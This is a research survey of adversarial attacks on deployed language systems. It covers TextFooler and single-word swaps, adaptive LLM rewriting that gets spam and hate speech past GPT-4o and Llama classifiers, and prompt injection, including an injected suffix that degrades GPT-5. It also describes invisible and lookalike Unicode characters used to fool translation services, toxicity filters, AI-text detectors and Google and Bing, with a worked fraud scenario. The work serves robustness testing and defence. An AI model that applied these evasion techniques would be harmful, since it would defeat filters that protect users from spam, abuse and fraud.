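# Robustness testing of deployed language systems against adversarial text

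## Adversarial text, deployed systems and how attacks are scored

Robustness testing of a language system measures how often it fails on adversarial text, which is text written or altered to make it fail. The failure may be any wrong result or a particular one that the attacker wants. The systems discussed here are products in public use: search engines, the AI answers that sometimes appear above search results, spam and toxicity filters, and voice assistants. They all act on words from strangers, some of whom profit from the system's errors. For example, a spammer wants the message delivered, and a shop owner wants a higher place in the search results than the shop has earned.

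Ordinary testing reveals little about how well a system withstands adversarial text. Developers normally run the system on a sample of texts and report the share it gets right. That share is an average over what people happen to write, whereas an attacker looks for texts the system gets wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. It adds that systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, and that tuning for robustness may reduce accuracy.

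Adversarial text can look like a typing error. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks that change single words or characters, describes attackers who swap a letter for its neighbour on the keyboard, or write "acheive" for "achieve", so that a human reader takes the result for careless writing. Unlike a careless typist, an attacker can search for an error that gets past the system. Suppose a message allows 100 different one-letter slips and exactly one of them would get it past a spam filter. A sender who makes one slip at random gets through 1% of the time, while a sender who can try all 100 always gets through. Testing with random typos is worthwhile because people do make them, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker who can search would succeed.

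### A search engine, from crawl to answer

Google Search is a convenient example because Google documents its three main stages. In the first, programs called crawlers download pages from the web. There is no central register of web pages, so the crawlers find nearly all of them by following links. In the second stage, indexing, Google analyses the text of each page, including its title and the descriptions attached to its images. It also groups near-duplicates together and may store the result in a very large database, the index. In the third stage, when a user types a query, the engine retrieves matching pages from the index and ranks them using hundreds of factors. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl or index a page, and many pages are left out.

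Sometimes a fourth step follows, in which a language model writes an answer. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, the ranking systems fetch pages and the model writes a response based on their contents, with links to them. According to Google, the model issues its own related queries. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for the best herbicides. Google shows AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its results page, only when its systems determine that they add something to the ordinary results, and Google says they often do not appear.

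Outsiders' text enters the pipeline when the crawler downloads a page. The indexing software processes the text, the ranking models score it, and if the page ranks well enough, the answer-writing model receives it as source material. Anyone can publish a page, and an attacker may not even need a website, because Google's AI answers also draw on what people write about products in blogs and forum discussions. The model also sends out its own queries, so a page can reach the answer through a search that the user never made. Planted text is text that an attacker publishes or sends in the expectation that a system will retrieve and use it.

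The other way adversarial text can enter the system is through the query. The user usually writes the query, but a user who pastes one from elsewhere may include characters that someone else wrote.

### A voice assistant, from sound to action

A voice assistant processes its input in more steps, starting with sound. Amazon's *What is the Alexa Skills Kit?* (July 2024 version) describes the steps for Alexa. The user speaks the wake word, and the device streams the speech to Amazon's servers. Software there turns the speech into words and works out what the user wants. Alexa then sends a structured request to a "skill", a small application that carries out the request and returns a response.

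In the middle step, an intent is an action that a skill can perform, and a slot is a blank in that action that the user's words fill. In an example from Amazon's *About Voice Interaction Models*, a user asks a travel skill to plan a trip to Moab on Friday. "Plan a trip" selects the intent NewTrip, "Moab" fills the city slot and "Friday" fills the date slot. For household devices, the chain is shorter but ends with a physical action. "Turn on the porch light" becomes a TurnOn request, and the skill that controls the lamp switches it on over the internet.

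Outsiders can introduce input to Alexa at several points. The microphone picks up whatever is audible, including a visitor or a television. Outside developers write many of the skills, including the names that invoke them, the phrases that trigger their intents and the replies that Alexa speaks. Amazon certifies each skill for quality, security and policy before publication, a check that the open web lacks. A skill that reads out news or reference material also brings in text from whoever wrote it. If the recogniser mishears a word, the later steps work from the wrong transcript and may do the wrong thing even if they process it correctly.

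### Threat models

Security researchers state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, which text they control, and what they know, because a claim that an attack works means little until readers know who could carry it out.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the kind of damage they cause. An integrity attack makes the system produce output that serves the attacker, such as a higher ranking for a poor page. An availability attack stops other people from using the system, and a privacy attack extracts information from it. For systems that generate text, they add misuse, in which someone gets around the operator's restrictions on what the system may produce.

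Attackers differ in how much of a system's text they control. A spammer writes the entire message that a filter classifies, while the owner of one web page controls only a tiny part of a search index and none of the query. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to submit queries to a system "query access" and the ability to alter material it uses "resource control". Resource control matters most where a language model works on retrieved material. In indirect prompt injection, planted text contains instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The victim is often the user, who wrote none of the planted text.

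Tests differ in how much the tester knows about the model. In a white-box test, the tester sees the model's internals and can make calculations that an outsider could not. The most important is the gradient, which estimates from a single backward pass through the model how much each possible change to the text would affect the result. Few real attackers have such access, but testers use it to find out how badly the model could fail. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's outputs. Gray-box tests fall between the two. The attacker may know, for instance, how the model is built but not the numbers it learned in training.

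Attackers who see only a system's outputs can still have very different amounts of information. Many black-box attacks in the laboratory use the model's confidence score after every trial change, which helps a lot. A person using a search engine sees an ordered list and no scores. Attackers in that position can build the attack against their own model, where they can see everything, and then try the finished text on the real target. This is called a transfer attack.

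### The four parts of a text attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for running attacks on language models, shows that sixteen classic attacks can all be described by the same four components. One example uses a sentiment classifier, built on the language model BERT, that labels reviews as positive or negative. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After an attack called TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

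The **goal function** defines success. Here the attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than the correct one, which with only two labels means "negative". Other tasks need other goals. In a machine translation example that Roth and colleagues take from earlier work, the goal is to make a particular wrong temperature, 22°C, appear in the German translation of an English sentence. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in the original achieves this.

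**Transformations** are the changes an attacker can make. TextFooler replaces words with near neighbours from a word embedding, a map in which words used in similar ways lie close together. An ordinary embedding can also place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together, because they appear in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses a corrected version that moves such pairs apart. "Spotless" lies near "perfect" in this version, so it is a candidate to replace it.

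**Constraints** reject candidates that change too much. The replacement must lie within a set distance of the original word and be the same part of speech, and a second model must rate the old and new sentences as similar in meaning. The attack may not change function words such as "by" and "the", which leaves three of the five words available. These constraints are an automatic substitute for checking validity, which is whether people would agree that the meaning is preserved.

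The **search method** determines which changes to try first, because even a short paragraph allows too many combinations to test. TextFooler ranks the words by how much each one affects the classifier's output, which an attacker can learn by deleting the word and measuring the change in the score. It then replaces words one at a time, starting with the most important, until the label changes or no candidates remain. In the example, it needed one replacement.

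Changing any one part of an attack makes it a different attack, often with a very different result. When two papers disagree, a difference in constraints is a particularly likely reason, because an attacker who may rewrite half the sentence will beat one who may alter only two words, however good the models are.

### Counting successes

Three scores recur throughout the literature, and an example with invented numbers shows how they relate. A classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test items correctly. An attacker then tries to alter each of those 940 items so that the classifier mislabels it, and succeeds with 752, leaving 188 correct answers.

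| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |
| Accuracy under attack | 188 of 1,000 | 18.8% |
| Attack success rate | 752 of 940 | 80% |

Both accuracies are calculated over all 1,000 test items. The attack success rate is calculated only over the attacks attempted, which exclude the 60 items that were wrong from the start because there was no correct answer to flip. Dividing the 752 successful attacks by 1,000 instead would give 75.2% for the same experiment.

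The choice of score can decide which of two models looks safer. Morris and colleagues trained one small sentiment classifier normally and another on examples altered by the TextFooler attack, a defence known as adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered text was 77.30% for the normally trained model and 61.85% for the adversarially trained one. Under a different attack, HotFlip, the normally trained model was still more accurate, at 64.57% compared with 55.75%. However, HotFlip flipped about 16.5% of that model's correct answers and only about 9.9% of the adversarially trained model's. Accuracy under attack is the more relevant score for users who want correct answers, while the share of correct answers flipped measures how much damage the attack added.

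The same experiment shows that a model's accuracy under attack depends on the attack, so no single figure describes it. The ordinary classifier kept 64.57% accuracy against HotFlip, 59.01% against an attack that used misspellings, and 2.23% against TextFooler. HotFlip, the only white-box attack of the three, did the least harm, probably because its recipe limits how many words it can change and TextFooler's doesn't. These results are from 2020, on a small model of an old type, and can't be applied to current systems, whose accuracy still depends on the attack.

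For deployed systems, the success rate is often the only one of the three scores available, because there may be no set of items with known right answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words in the output, or another language model, and any of them can be wrong. They mainly argue that two success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. They liken the usual mistake to comparing a three-year survival rate under one treatment with a two-year rate under another. Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets at each item, and those from small samples need confidence limits.

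### The model and the product around it

Most published attacks, including all those by Morris and colleagues, run against a model on its own. A deployed system is the whole product that people use, including its filters, ranking, permissions and interface, so a result for the model may not hold for the system.

Testing a ranking model alone may overstate the danger. Google lists more than a dozen ranking systems besides BERT and neural matching, which interpret the language of queries and pages. Spam detection removes some pages, deduplication hides near-copies, and a diversity rule generally limits any one site to two listings among the top results. A page that fools a language model must still get past these other systems. Suppose, hypothetically, that a doctored page fools the ranking model 80% of the time, but only one such page in ten is indexed and survives the spam filter. Then about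 8% reach the searcher. This assumes that fooling the model and getting past indexing and the spam filter are independent, which may well not be true, since text contorted enough to fool a ranking model might look like spam.

A test of the model alone can also understate the danger, because an error that only affects a score in the laboratory can cause harm in a deployed system. For example, an assistant with permission to read and send email could misread one message and leak others as a result. Vassilev and colleagues note that the impact of an attack depends on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. They also warn that detectors placed around a model can themselves be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the operator's standing instructions and the amount of randomness in the model's output as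 part of the target, so two products that run the same model with different settings are different targets.

Testing the product directly solves this problem but creates others. The tester is usually an outsider with black-box access, and the operator may change the system from one day to the next. When an attack fails, the tester cannot tell from the result whether the model resisted it or a spam filter removed the page before the model processed it.

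## TextFooler and the gap between test accuracy and accuracy under attack

TextFooler, the word-swapping attack that replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless" in the earlier example, dates from 2019. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) ran it against BERT, then one of the best text classifiers, and several older models. The attack cut their accuracy from between 70% and 98% on ordinary test items to below 20% in every case. The robustness benchmark *ZeroGAR* (2026) still uses TextFooler as its main word-level attack, because text that a language model has rewritten may differ too visibly from the original.

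### How TextFooler chooses its words

TextFooler is a black-box attack that relies on the model's confidence scores. To rank the words, it deletes each one in turn and calculates:

importance of a word = confidence in the correct label with the word − confidence without it

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a film review is negative. If deleting "contrived" cuts that to 60%, the word scores 0.35, while a word like "characters", whose deletion cuts it only to 94%, would score 0.01. When a deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the new label's gain in confidence to the score, which ranks the word higher.

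For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near neighbours from the word embedding, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word (1 means that the two words' vectors point the same way). It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, and a second model scores how close the result is to an earlier version. In the published pseudocode, that version is the sentence as altered so far, so several small changes could add up to a large one, but the accompanying text describes a comparison with the original sentence.

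If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. In one review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier misclassified the review.

### Accuracy before and after the attack

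Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of text classifier: BERT and two older neural networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM. They also attacked models for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each test used 1,000 randomly chosen items. These are the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
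|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
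| Entailment (MultiNLI, matched) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of how the models would compare under attack. On full-length film reviews, WordCNN scored 89.2%, WordLSTM 89.8% and BERT 90.9%. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0% for WordCNN, 0.3% for WordLSTM and 13.6% for BERT. For WordCNN, the attack needed to change only 3.5% of the words.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the choice of which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the short film reviews right, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

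On fake news, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to make it label a fake one as real. Someone who publishes fake news needs the harder change, so the 19.3% accuracy under attack overstates how much TextFooler would help them.

The attack also depends on access to the target model's confidence scores. On full-length film reviews, it queried BERT for a score over 1,000 times per review. To test the attack without this access, Jin and colleagues gave BERT the reviews that had fooled WordLSTM, and BERT classified 87.9% of them correctly. Adversarial examples transferred better between models on entailment, where InferSent classified only 58.2% of the examples made for BERT correctly.

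### Siri, Alexa and the systems actually tested

According to MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you*, TextFooler could trick the types of language system that help power Google's search results and let people talk to Siri and Alexa. Jin and colleagues tested it on models they had trained themselves on public datasets, not on any of these products. The MIT article mentions only "three target models", including BERT.

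BERT is the closest link to a real product, since Google uses it in search, but the copies in the experiment classified reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences rather than ranking web pages. The link to Alexa is weaker still, because Alexa returns an action or a reply without the confidence scores that TextFooler needs, and the swapped words would first have to get through speech recognition. The article also gives the share of words changed as only 10%, but the attack on BERT stayed within that figure on just one of the seven datasets in the table.

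### Were the flips real errors?

A classifier is right to change its label if a word swap turns a good review into a bad one. To check for this, Jin and colleagues had two human judges per task assess 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the entailment pairs. The judges also rated each altered text's similarity to the original as 1 (similar), 0.5 (ambiguous) or 0 (dissimilar), and the average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the entailment pairs.

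Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued against asking judges whether two sentences are "similar", because people call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Ten people rated each example. TextFooler's successful attacks averaged 3.28, which is closer to "not sure" than to "agree" and below the researchers' proposed pass mark of 4. In one case, TextFooler turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which was arguably correct because the new wording is negative.

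"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until human judges on average agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. On the short film reviews, it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, which would leave a classifier with 86% clean accuracy at about 77% under attack.

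The two similarity thresholds caused nearly all of that drop, and the one for individual words caused most of it. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word threshold, the success rate on the short reviews rose to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. A threshold this strict probably also rejects some swaps that readers would accept, so the 10.6% success rate may be too low.

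The largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), covered more attacks. It surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, all of which had fooled a small model related to BERT. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order. For each text, they labelled the sentiment, rated the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they tried to pick out the changed words, and compared altered texts with their originals.

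Participants gave the correct sentiment to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. For the attacks BAE and CLARE, participants were right 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. For TextFooler, they were right 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals.

The same participants rated TextFooler's preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, and suspected that a computer was involved in 61.5% of its texts, compared with 21.43% of originals. These results fit those of Morris and colleagues. TextFooler usually keeps a review's sentiment but often damages the rest of its meaning. Judged on sentiment alone, most of its flips were real errors by the model. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar figure in *Contrasting Human- and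 Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, where 93% of TextFooler's flips on longer film reviews kept their sentiment. They also asked 43 people to make the same kind of word swaps by hand. The volunteers fooled the model in 48.8% of cases, and only 58% of those texts kept their sentiment, so TextFooler did better on both measures.

The right standard depends on the attacker. An abusive comment with odd grammar may still hurt, while a phishing email in strange English is likely to put off its victim. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only sentiment, in English texts of at most 50 words, so their figures may not hold for spam or abuse.

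### Correcting the 1,000-item example

The invented test from the previous section shows how much validity can matter. The classifier first got 940 of 1,000 answers right, and the attacker flipped 752 of those. Suppose that half of the flips changed the meaning. Half is a high estimate for TextFooler if only changes in sentiment count, but not for every attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on models that link images with text, cites a 2023 result in which 56.5% of attacks changed the meaning.

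| Score | All flips | Valid flips only |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 752 | 376 |
| Attack success rate | 752 of 940 = 80% | 376 of 940 = 40% |
| Accuracy under attack | 188 of 1,000 = 18.8% | 564 of 1,000 = 56.4% |

The 564 consists of the 188 answers that the attacker never flipped and the 376 whose flips no longer count.

The corrected accuracy of 56.4% is the best case for the classifier, because it assumes that no valid change would flip any of the 376 items with invalid flips. TextFooler stops searching an item at the first flip, even if that flip is invalid. A real attacker who saw that a swap had ruined the message could reject it and keep looking. If further searching found a valid change for 100 of the 376 items, the success rate would rise to 50.6% and accuracy under attack would fall to 46.4%. If it found one for all 376, accuracy would return to 18.8%.

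It is better to check the meaning during the search, as Morris and colleagues did in their stricter version, because the attack then continues after a bad swap. When they tried a more thorough search under the same strict limits, success on the short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 12.0%, but the attack needed about 4,432 queries per text instead of 27. On that dataset, at least, the simpler search seems to have left few valid synonym swaps to find.

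### Attacks that change a single word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many attacks changed more words than necessary. Of TextFooler's successes on short film reviews, 49.2% had altered only one word. The researchers, mostly at MIT, built an attack and a defence based on single-word changes, and *Expert Systems* published the work in July 2025. MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025) explains that this matters in practice because companies use classifiers to screen a chatbot's replies before customers see them. A bank, for instance, may want to block anything that could count as financial advice.

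Xu and colleagues define one measure for words and one for classifiers. A word's κ (kappa) is the share of correctly classified sentences in which substituting it for at least one other word changes the classifier's prediction. A classifier's ρ (rho) is the share of all sentence–word pairs in which no such substitution changes the prediction, which equals 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary.

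An exhaustive count for BERT on film reviews took 115 hours on a graphics processor. It showed that 95% of vocabulary words could each flip BERT's classification of at least 12.4% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip as many as 49.4%. MIT's article says that these words account for almost half of all the flips, which is a different and much larger claim. The counts ignore meaning, so they include many swaps that turn the sentence into nonsense.

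The attack, SP-Attack, adds the missing checks. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position and keeps the flipped sentence that scores best on similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 93.5% of film reviews, compared with 72.4% for TextFooler. Human judges thought 93% of its successful examples kept the original label, compared with 69% of TextFooler's. Multiplying the two figures gives a valid success rate of about 87% for SP-Attack and 50% for TextFooler. The 69% is well below the 92% that Jin and colleagues reported on the same dataset, though for a different target model. A gap that large is a reason not to rely on any one panel of judges.

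Finding the powerful words requires gradients, so that step needs white-box access to the model. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who works out the list and leaks it to people without that access.

Their defence retrains the classifier on sentences with altered words. Earlier results for this kind of training were mixed. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues, averaging over five training runs, found no significant gain in robustness. The new defence did better, and changed BERT's clean accuracy by little more than one point at most:

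| Dataset (BERT) | SP-Attack success, undefended | SP-Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 33.7% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% |

MIT's article reports that the attack success rate fell from 66% to 33.7%. The 66% matches the rate for a classifier that the researchers had retrained with random word changes, so the drop from an undefended classifier was larger. But the defence did not always help, and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the attack success rate on the MR film reviews went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

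The defended BERT also shows how a high average can mislead. Its ρ on film reviews was 99.8% for sentences from the training set. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, the remaining 0.2% means that about 60 words per sentence, on average, would flip the label, and an attacker needs only one. On unseen test sentences, ρ was 83.1%.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without special training when the operator describes the task in ordinary words and supplies the message. For these classifiers, the gap between test accuracy and accuracy under attack has narrowed against simple edits to words and characters, but it remains wide against an attacker who can rewrite the message and try again.

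Running TextFooler on newer models would give the most direct comparison, but the test in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) was too small to settle anything. The paper reports a 0% success rate for TextFooler against Flan-T5, a 250-million-parameter model, and calls the model remarkably resilient. However, Flan-T5's accuracy on unaltered text was only 35%, and the attack seems to have had just seven correct answers to flip. An attack that works a third of the time would fail on all seven in about 6% of such tests.

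Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two large models from 2024. One attack, PromptAttack, makes changes such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases without studying why the target gave its answer. In their own adaptive attack, one language model explains why the target chose its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the message. A fourth checks that the meaning is still close to the original. If the attempt fails, the process repeats for up to eight rounds of feedback. The attacker sees only the target's label, not a confidence score, and attacking GPT-4o costs about seven cents per message. The table gives success rates among messages that the target classified correctly before the attack.

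| Task | GPT-4o, simple edits | GPT-4o, adaptive rewriting | Llama-3-70B, simple edits | Llama-3-70B, adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam texts (SMS) | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Spam, second dataset | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 0.0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The figures for simple edits are an improvement on the BERT era, when even randomly chosen synonyms lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews by about 18 points. They don't show that these models would withstand TextFooler, though, because PromptAttack, unlike TextFooler, doesn't test word swaps one by one and build on those that work.

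The adaptive figures may be too high, for the reason Morris and colleagues identified in 2020. For the results in the table, the target model both rewrote the message and judged whether the rewrite kept its meaning. Sultana and colleagues inspected rewrites from a simpler version of their attack and found that Llama had given high similarity scores to some that kept only fragments of the message. When GPT-4o did the rewriting and judging instead, the success rate against Llama fell from 86% to 53% on toxic comments and from 100% to 61% on fake news. The hate speech results need the most caution, since the easiest way to stop a model from classifying a message as hateful is to make the message less hateful. Even if half of the successes on SMS spam were invalid, about a quarter of the spam that GPT-4o had caught would still get through.

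The effect of character changes depends on the model and on how they alter its tokens, the chunks of text it reads. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, solved 91.4% of a set of maths problems when every character was a separate token, compared with 94.1% normally. Llama3.1-70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. The tests used maths problems and involved no attacker, so they show only that large models can read badly broken text. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found much heavier losses in a fine-tuned model. It lost 72% of its correct answers when an invisible character was added after every letter, but far fewer when edits left most tokens intact.

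Small classifiers are still easy to fool this way. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test of a machine-written text detector built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Replacing 20% of the characters with lookalikes from other alphabets cut the detection rate from 100% to 59%. With about 15 replacements per text, 13% of the texts evaded detection.

Unlike BERT, large language models can also treat part of a message as an instruction, which makes them vulnerable to prompt injection. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) measured the effect of adding a prompt-injection suffix to texts for sentiment classification. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 85.0%. GPT-5, the newer model, was more accurate on clean text, but its accuracy fell further, from 93.0% to 47.5%.

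## Invisible characters in Google and Bing search

Some changes alter the codes that software processes but leave the text looking the same on screen, so a careful reader can't spot them as they could a swapped word or an odd spelling. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues used such changes against translation services and toxicity filters in *Bad Characters* (2021). Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used them against Google and Bing in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023).

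### Why identical text can have different codes

Computers store text as numbers. Nearly all websites use Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number. To display text, a program looks up the character for each number, follows any formatting instructions and draws the shapes from a font. Different sequences of numbers can therefore look the same on screen. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", for example, have separate numbers because they belong to different alphabets, but most fonts draw them alike. Software that compares the numbers treats them as different letters.

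*Bad Characters* groups these changes into four families. The first uses invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, which take up no room on the screen. A string that displays as "123" can contain 100 characters if 97 of them are invisible.

The second family replaces letters with lookalikes, also called homoglyphs. In 2021, Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal". When the researchers replaced one Latin "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike, Google Translate produced the Russian word for "father".

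Reordering, the third family, uses the Unicode control characters that set display direction, which let writers mix right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic with English. An attacker can store "god" with an instruction to display it from right to left, and the reader sees "dog". In one of the researchers' examples, a sentence told the reader to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, and the French translation showed 4321.

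The last family adds extra letters and then deletes them with backspace characters. A program that applies the backspaces displays neither the letters nor the backspaces, but a language model may process both. This family is the hardest to use in practice because most web browsers show traces of the change and most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard.

All four families interfere with how a model divides text into tokens. An invisible character can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, and a lookalike can turn it into a word the model was never trained on. The four families also largely avoid the validity problem that affects TextFooler, because readers see the original words. Lookalikes are a partial exception because they look different from the original characters in some fonts.

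Scammers were using these tricks before researchers studied them as attacks on language models. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) mentions a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters in malicious links to get them past the security checks in Microsoft's Office 365. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and lookalike characters arrived intact by SMS and by RCS, a newer messaging standard, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

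### Tests on commercial translation and toxicity services

The attack in *Bad Characters* is a black-box search. It starts with changes at random positions, measures their effect on the output, and repeatedly combines the most effective candidates. The researchers allowed up to five changes per text.

Because commercial services charge for access, the researchers attacked only 20 sentences on each of two services, Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translation service. They scored the output by its overlap with a reference translation. Scores fell on both services as the number of changes rose, and sentences altered to fool one service were also translated less accurately by the other.

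The researchers also tested toxicity detection, using 50 sentences on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for abuse, and 250 on an open-source classifier from IBM. Lookalikes, reordering and deletion made both systems miss more toxic sentences, and cut the IBM classifier's performance by up to 75%. In one example, the toxicity score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after the researchers inserted five letters, each followed by a backspace. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, probably because its tokenizer discards them.

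Unlike TextFooler, the attack works almost as well without the model's confidence scores. Boucher and colleagues tried to make an open-source entailment model output each of its three possible labels in turn. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts when they could see confidence scores and 79.6% when they could see only the label. Both figures overstate the attack's effect, because one of the three target labels was always the correct one, so about a third of the attempts should have succeeded without any change.

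### How the attack works on a search engine

In *Boosting Big Brother*, the attacker can publish web pages but cannot alter the search engine or push those pages above similar ones. The attacker aims to get the pages onto the first page of results for one particular query.

Suppose a fraudster wants to sell a useless drug. A search for its unaltered name would bring up medical sites that contradict the fraudster's claims. The fraudster therefore builds several websites praising the drug, alters its name in the same invisible way on all of them, and waits for search engines to index them. The fraudster then advertises the drug on social media under the altered name. When a cautious reader copies that name into a search engine to check it, the fraudster's sites come up first because few other pages contain the exact sequence of character codes. These results seem to confirm the advertisement.

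The alteration also hides the sites from people who type the name normally. *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, points out that regulators would be among those who miss the sites.

### An altered copy of Simple Wikipedia

Boucher and colleagues ran their tests on Simple Wikipedia, an edition in basic English that had 224,219 articles at the time. They indexed the whole encyclopedia once for each kind of change in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that they ran on their own computer. Nobody can load pages directly into Google or Bing, so they put a copy on a public website and asked Google and Bing to crawl it. They limited this part to 100 randomly chosen articles.

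Each article appeared in eight versions, including an unaltered control. Three versions had an invisible character between every pair of letters: a zero-width space, a zero-width joiner or a zero-width non-joiner. Another replaced every letter with a random lookalike, and another stored the text backwards with an instruction to display it forwards. The last two used different deletion characters.

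The researchers defined three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Disruption compares the results for a plain query with those for its altered twin. It equals 1 minus the share of the original results that the altered query still returns. If the altered query returns 3 of the original 10 results, disruption is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.
- Hiding is 1 if a plain query fails to bring up the altered page on the first page of results, and 0 if it succeeds.
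- Surfacing is 1 if an altered query brings up the page altered in the same way on the first page of results, and 0 otherwise.

The fraudster needs both hiding and surfacing. Disruption is a looser measure because it doesn't record whether the replacement results are worse or who published them.

### Hiding and surfacing scores

Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), gives the average scores from these experiments. They appear here as percentages, with hiding scores before surfacing scores.

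| Change | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0 / 39 | 2 / 98 | 1 / 98 |
| Zero-width space | 100 / 45 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 0 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 / 45 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 99 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 / 34 | 100 / 73 | 100 / 99 |
| Lookalikes | 100 / 97 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 99 |
| Reordering | 100 / 98 | 79 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
| Backspace | 100 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 100 / 99 |
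| Delete | 96 / 18 | 71 / 57 | 100 / 99 |

On Google, lookalikes and reordering met almost all of the fraudster's needs. The two joiners failed because Google found pages containing them through ordinary queries nearly every time. Google previously handled joiners less well. *Bad Characters* reports that a search for "The meaning of life" once returned about 990 million results, while the same words with 250 zero-width joiners returned none.

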